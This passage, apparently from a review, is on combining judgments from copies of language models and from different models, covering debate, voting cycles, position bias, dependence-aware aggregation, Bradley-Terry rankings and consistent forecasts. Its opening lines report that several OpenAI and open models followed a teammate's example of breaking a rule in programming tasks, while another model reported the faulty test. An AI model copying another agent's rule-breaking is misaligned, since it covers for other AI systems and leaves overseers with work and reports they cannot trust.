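Susceptibility also depends on the model. All five OpenAI models in the study and two small open ones followed a teammate's example, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Every task was a programming problem with a rule to break, so the experiments don't show how readily a factual mistake would spread.

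### Debate and coherence across questions

These debate experiments scored answers one question at a time, usually against a key. None tested coherence across questions, such as whether separate debates on A against B, B against C and A against C produce a consistent ranking, or whether the probabilities that debates produce for an event and its negation add up to 1.

The counting model predicts that debate followed by a vote would remove random inconsistency less well than voting alone. Suppose copies favour A over B, B over C and A over C, with starting weights of 6 and 4 for each pair. If 101 copies vote on each pair, the majority choices form a cycle about 2% of the time. If they hold one round of debate before each vote, the rate rises to about 6%, because some debates drift to the less favoured option.

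For copies with a shared cyclic tendency of the same strength, a round of debate would lower the rate of cycles from 94% to about 82%, but only by adding noise, which would bring the copies no closer to a ranking.

Copies that judge arguments could do better than this. A debate might lead them to adopt an explicit principle, such as always comparing average payoffs, and apply it to every pair. But they might equally find a persuasive case for one option in one debate and for another in the next. Since Du and colleagues' copies almost always converged, each group would probably end up unanimous. In the usual format, copies arguing about tea and coffee also don't see what another group decided about coffee and juice, so even an excellent critic among them could not point out a cycle.

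## Attempts to repair shared error and inconsistency

A vote among copies keeps the errors they share, and separate debates provide no way to detect conflicts between their conclusions. Researchers have tried to address the first problem by using voters that make different errors, so that they can outvote one another's mistakes. They have tried to address the second by adjusting the combined answers until they are consistent.

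A method can repair shared error without repairing inconsistency, or the reverse. Suppose three models rank three cities by population, and the true order is ABC. The models answer ABC, BCA and CAB, so the first gets all three pairs right and the others get one each, an average of 56%. A majority vote correctly ranks A over B and B over C, but wrongly ranks C over A. The vote gets 67% of the pairs right, but its answers form a cycle even though each model's ranking was consistent.

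To get a ranking back, someone has to reverse one of the majorities. Every majority is two to one, so the vote counts are no guide to which one to reverse. A random choice restores the true order a third of the time and otherwise leaves only one of the three pairs right. The resulting ranking is always consistent, but its average accuracy falls back to 56%.

### Varying the wording and the order of options

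Some of the error that copies share comes from the prompt, and varying the prompt can average that part away. Suppose an estimate of a river's length has four independent sources of error, with typical sizes of 30 km for error common to all models, 40 km for error specific to the model, 40 km for the effect of the wording and 50 km for random variation between samples. The squares of these figures add up to the square of the typical total error. Averaging over 25 wordings, models or samples divides the square for that source by 25.

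| Estimates averaged | Typical error |
|---|---|
| A single estimate | 81 km |
| 25 copies, all with one wording | 65 km |
| 25 copies, each with its own wording | 52 km |
| 25 equally good models, each with its own wording | 34 km |

No matter how many wordings the copies get, their typical error can't fall below 50 km, because the first two sources of error remain. Wording may matter less in practice than in this example, since Ding found that many of GPT-4.1's confident errors recurred when other people asked the same question in their own words.

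Option order is easier to vary. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge which of two responses better followed an instruction. With GPT-4-Turbo, averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles than picking one order at random.

Averaging GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments over both orders of the responses slightly increased the number of cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Reversing the order changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences on more than 96% of instructions. Averaging cancelled the effect of position but often left a probability close to one half, so tiny differences decided the choice. GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices formed a cycle on 21% to 23% of instructions, not far below the 25% that coin flips would produce. GPT-4-Turbo's choices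 formed a cycle on 4% of instructions when the three responses came from models of clearly different quality, and on 8% when the models were similar.

Some of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles occurred on instructions where reversing the order changed none of its preferences, so position can't be the only cause. Asking the judges to reason first reduced their position bias but produced more cycles.

### Pooling different systems

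Mixing models goes further than varying prompts, and it has helped debates as well as plain votes. A recent large-scale example comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of ten professional forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The gap had been 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

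Individually, the professionals still did better. Four of them outscored every bot, and they took six of the top ten places. Since the teams tied, the bots may have gained more from pooling than the professionals did. This is only a guess, because the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. A test that did would compare the team with its best member and with ten runs of that member. The bots may also differ in how they search for information and prompt their models, and some may use the same underlying model. Better models alone could explain the improvement since 2025.

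The results show that a bigger pool isn't necessarily better. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and teams of 30 or more did worse than the team of ten. Adding much weaker forecasters for the sake of diversity is of little use, and knowing which ones to leave out requires a record of past results. The scores measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the team's forecasts on related questions were consistent.

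### Rules that allow for dependence between judges

If the voters can't be made independent, a better rule for combining their votes might account for their dependence. Kohli found that better rules closed little of the gap between nine real judges and independent ones, but papers on some newer methods report larger gains.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model from physics that describes how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up. Write Jⱼ = 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 if the judge votes no. For a given true answer, the probability of a pattern of votes is proportional to

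exp( Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ )

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The number hⱼ reflects how readily judge j votes yes, and Wⱼₖ how strongly judges j and k tend to vote yes together. The rule picks the answer under which the observed votes are more probable, after allowing for how common each answer is. If the W's are the same for both answers, this reduces to a weighted vote. If they differ, pairs of votes count as evidence too.

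Balasubramanian and colleagues proved that rules that combine judges' votes as if they were independent can keep failing as judges are added, even if every judge beats chance. Suppose a large panel decides whether comments are toxic. When a comment is harmless, about 30% of the judges call it toxic. For 80% of toxic comments, 90% of the judges call the comment toxic. For the other 20%, only 10% do, perhaps because most judges miss the same coded insult. Each judge is right on 70% of harmless comments and 74% of toxic ones, but a majority vote misses 20% of the toxic comments, however large the panel.

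A rule that correctly modeled the dependence among judges would make almost no mistakes on a large panel. It would treat a comment as harmless if about 30% of judges call it toxic, and as toxic if about 90% or about 10% do, so a nearly unanimous verdict of "harmless" would suggest that the comment is toxic.

The votes alone can't justify that reading, because they would look the same if the comments in the 10% group were harmless and especially easy to recognise. The method needs no answer key, only the votes of the same judges on many items, but it relies on an assumed form of dependence to separate agreement that reflects error from agreement that reflects knowledge.

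With six judges from four companies and 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled training items per task, the method was more accurate than a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 80% to 90% at judging whether a passage answers a question, from 69% to 79% on toxic comments, and from 60% to 68% at assessing summaries. Weighted votes that assume independence gained only one to three points over a majority vote.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as a mixture of the response's true quality and hidden influences such as its length. It uses the correlations between scores on many items to separate direct links between particular judges from a few factors that affect many judges at once. By default, it takes the strongest factor to be quality, assuming that quality affects the judges' scores more than anything else they have in common. If length had a stronger effect on all the judges,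 the method would mistake length for quality. When the assumption is doubtful, a small set of human ratings can be used to identify which factor is quality.

On six sets of scores, one version of CARE had a lower average error than any of the four other methods tested. The largest reported reduction was 26.8%, compared with a majority vote on a set called UltraFeedback. Compared with a plain average of the scores, the reduction on that set was 9%. On six sets of yes/no judgments and preferences, the better of two versions beat every alternative on five, but picking the right version matters. On one set of preferences, one version was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for a majority vote.

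Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, weight each model by its accuracy x. With K possible answers, the weight is

ln( (K − 1)x / (1 − x) )

When four models are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on questions with two answers, their votes get weights of 0.41, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20. The other three can therefore outvote the best model only if they all choose the other answer. In a simulation with these accuracies, the weighted vote was right 91.4% of the time, compared with 90.3% for the best model alone and 85.1% for a majority vote.

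Ai and colleagues estimate models' accuracy without an answer key, using how often the models agree with one another across many questions. They also propose Inverse Surprising Popularity, a voting rule that uses the same agreement data directly. For each answer, the rule calculates how many votes would be expected if the other models had answered differently, then picks the answer whose actual votes exceed that number by the most. The main proofs assume that models err independently given the right answer. A shared misconception violates this assumption and can make the models that hold it look reliable.

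On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the estimated weights raised the combined accuracy of four models from 89.3% to 90.4%, still below the best single model's 91.0%. On questions where at least two of the four chose the same wrong option, accuracy rose from 17.2% to 24.8%. A majority vote can be right on such a question only if the other two models are both right and the tie is broken in their favor, so better tie-breaking probably accounts for much of the gain.

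### Why these rules do little for copies

All three methods learn from differences between judges, and copies have none. Adding copies gives a more precise estimate of how likely the model is to give each answer, but not whether a likely answer reflects knowledge or a misconception. CARE would also be unable to separate its hidden factors. If a model's scores depend on both quality and length, every copy gives the two the same relative weights, so the effects of quality and length can't be separated using the copies' scores. Different models weight them differently, and CARE can use those differences to try to separate them.

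Copies of a model are equally accurate, so weighting their votes by accuracy amounts to a majority vote. Ai and colleagues prove that a majority vote is the best possible rule for equally accurate voters, and cite repeated sampling from one model as an example of such voters. But the proof assumes that the votes are independent given the right answer, and copies' votes are not independent across a mix of easy and hard questions. In the earlier example of 11 copies splitting 7–4, the minority's answer was the better choice, but finding that out required questions with known answers.

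The samples' reasoning may contain information that the final answers don't. In *A Delegation-Based Aggregator for Multi-Sample LLM Inference*, by Sakai, Song and Larson, a voter whose sampled answers are mixed can give part of its weight to other voters, with more going to those whose reasoning is similar. This beat a majority vote by 1.5 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The gain is modest, and giving more weight to similar reasoning could also spread a shared mistake.

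### Turning conflicting comparisons into a ranking

The simplest way to impose coherence on comparisons is to give each option a single score. In the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

A program chooses the scores that make the observed results most probable. These scores always rank the options, possibly with ties, and also predict how strong each preference should be. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C 84% of the time.

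Xu and colleagues applied this to a leaderboard that ranks language models by how often a judge prefers their responses to those of one baseline model. They ranked 20 models 20 times, using a different model as the baseline each time, and only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking. They then compared every pair of models and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. After they corrected for the judge's preference for long responses, the rank correlation with a leaderboard based on human votes rose from 95.0% to 96.4%.

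Removing cycles can't explain that gain, because no three models formed a cycle when the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions and both orders. The preferences did show smaller departures from the model's predictions, but the full tournament also had the advantage of comparing each model with 19 opponents instead of one.

*Voting with the Graph* (2025) removes cycles directly, by looking for the largest set of preferences that contains no cycle. It reports cycles in 5% to 9% of evaluations by leading models and attributes them mainly to random error. For example, if the true ranking of four essays is ABCD, and a judge gets five of the six pairs right but picks D over A, the result is three cycles: A–B–D, A–C–D and A–B–C–D. Deleting the wrong preference breaks all three, because it is the only one they share.

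The method could also remove a mistake that every copy makes, if the mistake conflicts with enough correct answers. But if every copy wrongly preferred D to A, B and C, the choices would form the ranking DABC, with no cycle to reveal the error.

*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of repair in a method called PGED, which merges the preferences of several models and then removes the cycles. Combined in this way, small models such as Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B outperformed the much larger Qwen2-72B. That comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from mixing models and how much from removing cycles.

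### Adjusting linked probabilities

Paleka and colleagues measured how far an opponent could exploit conflicting forecasts, and also built a forecaster that corrects the conflicts. The forecaster, described in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), treats a model's probabilities as the opening prices of an automated market, in which trading moves the prices. An opponent looks for the new prices that would give it the largest guaranteed profit, and the forecaster reports those prices instead of the model's original answers.

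For an event and its negation, the calculation is short. Suppose a model gives the event 65% and its negation 45%. The first answer puts the odds of the event at 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, and the second puts them at 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. The best new price corresponds to the geometric mean of the two odds, 1.51, so the corrected forecasts are 60% and 40%. The guaranteed profit is just over 0.01, enough to fail the consistency check, which sets its limit at 0.01. (The Dutch book for the same probabilities cost ten cents because it assumed that prices stay fixed.)

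Unlike a forced ranking, this repair is guaranteed to improve the combined score of the two forecasts. The market pays according to the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is also a standard score for forecasts, so the guaranteed profit is also a guaranteed improvement in their combined score.

The improvement can still be tiny compared with the remaining error. For example, forecasts of 65% that an event will happen and 45% that it won't can be made coherent by changing them to 60% and 40%, which add up to 100%. If events of this kind happen only 10% of the time, this change achieves about 1% of the improvement that forecasts of 10% and 90% would bring.

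### Forcing a ranking onto a shared cycle

In the earlier example, copies of a model pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time. With 101 votes on each pair, the majorities nearly always form a cycle. Deleting the narrowest majority turns the cycle into a ranking, but the margins differ only by chance, so the ranking is ABC, BCA or CAB, each about a third of the time. Removing the cycle this way makes the result less repeatable. Two separate panels produce the same ranking only about a third of the time, whereas their original majorities match on all three pairs about 88% of the time. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the underlying frequencies would instead give a three-way tie, even though the copies clearly favor one option in every pair.

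If the copies choose one option in each pair more often than the other, enough votes will make the ranking repeatable, but it will still depend on the method used to combine the votes. Suppose the copies pick A over B 56% of the time, B over C 75% and C over A 52%. Deleting the narrowest majority, C over A, gives the ranking ABC. When every pair has the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry scores rank the options by overall win rate. Those rates are 59.5% for B, 52% for A and 38.5% for C, so the ranking is BAC.

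Both rankings are coherent, but they disagree about which option is best. A census can show whether either ranking is right if the options are cities ranked by population, but there is no such check if the options are drinks. Neither ranking describes what the copies prefer, because if asked again they would still lean towards A over B, B over C and C over A.
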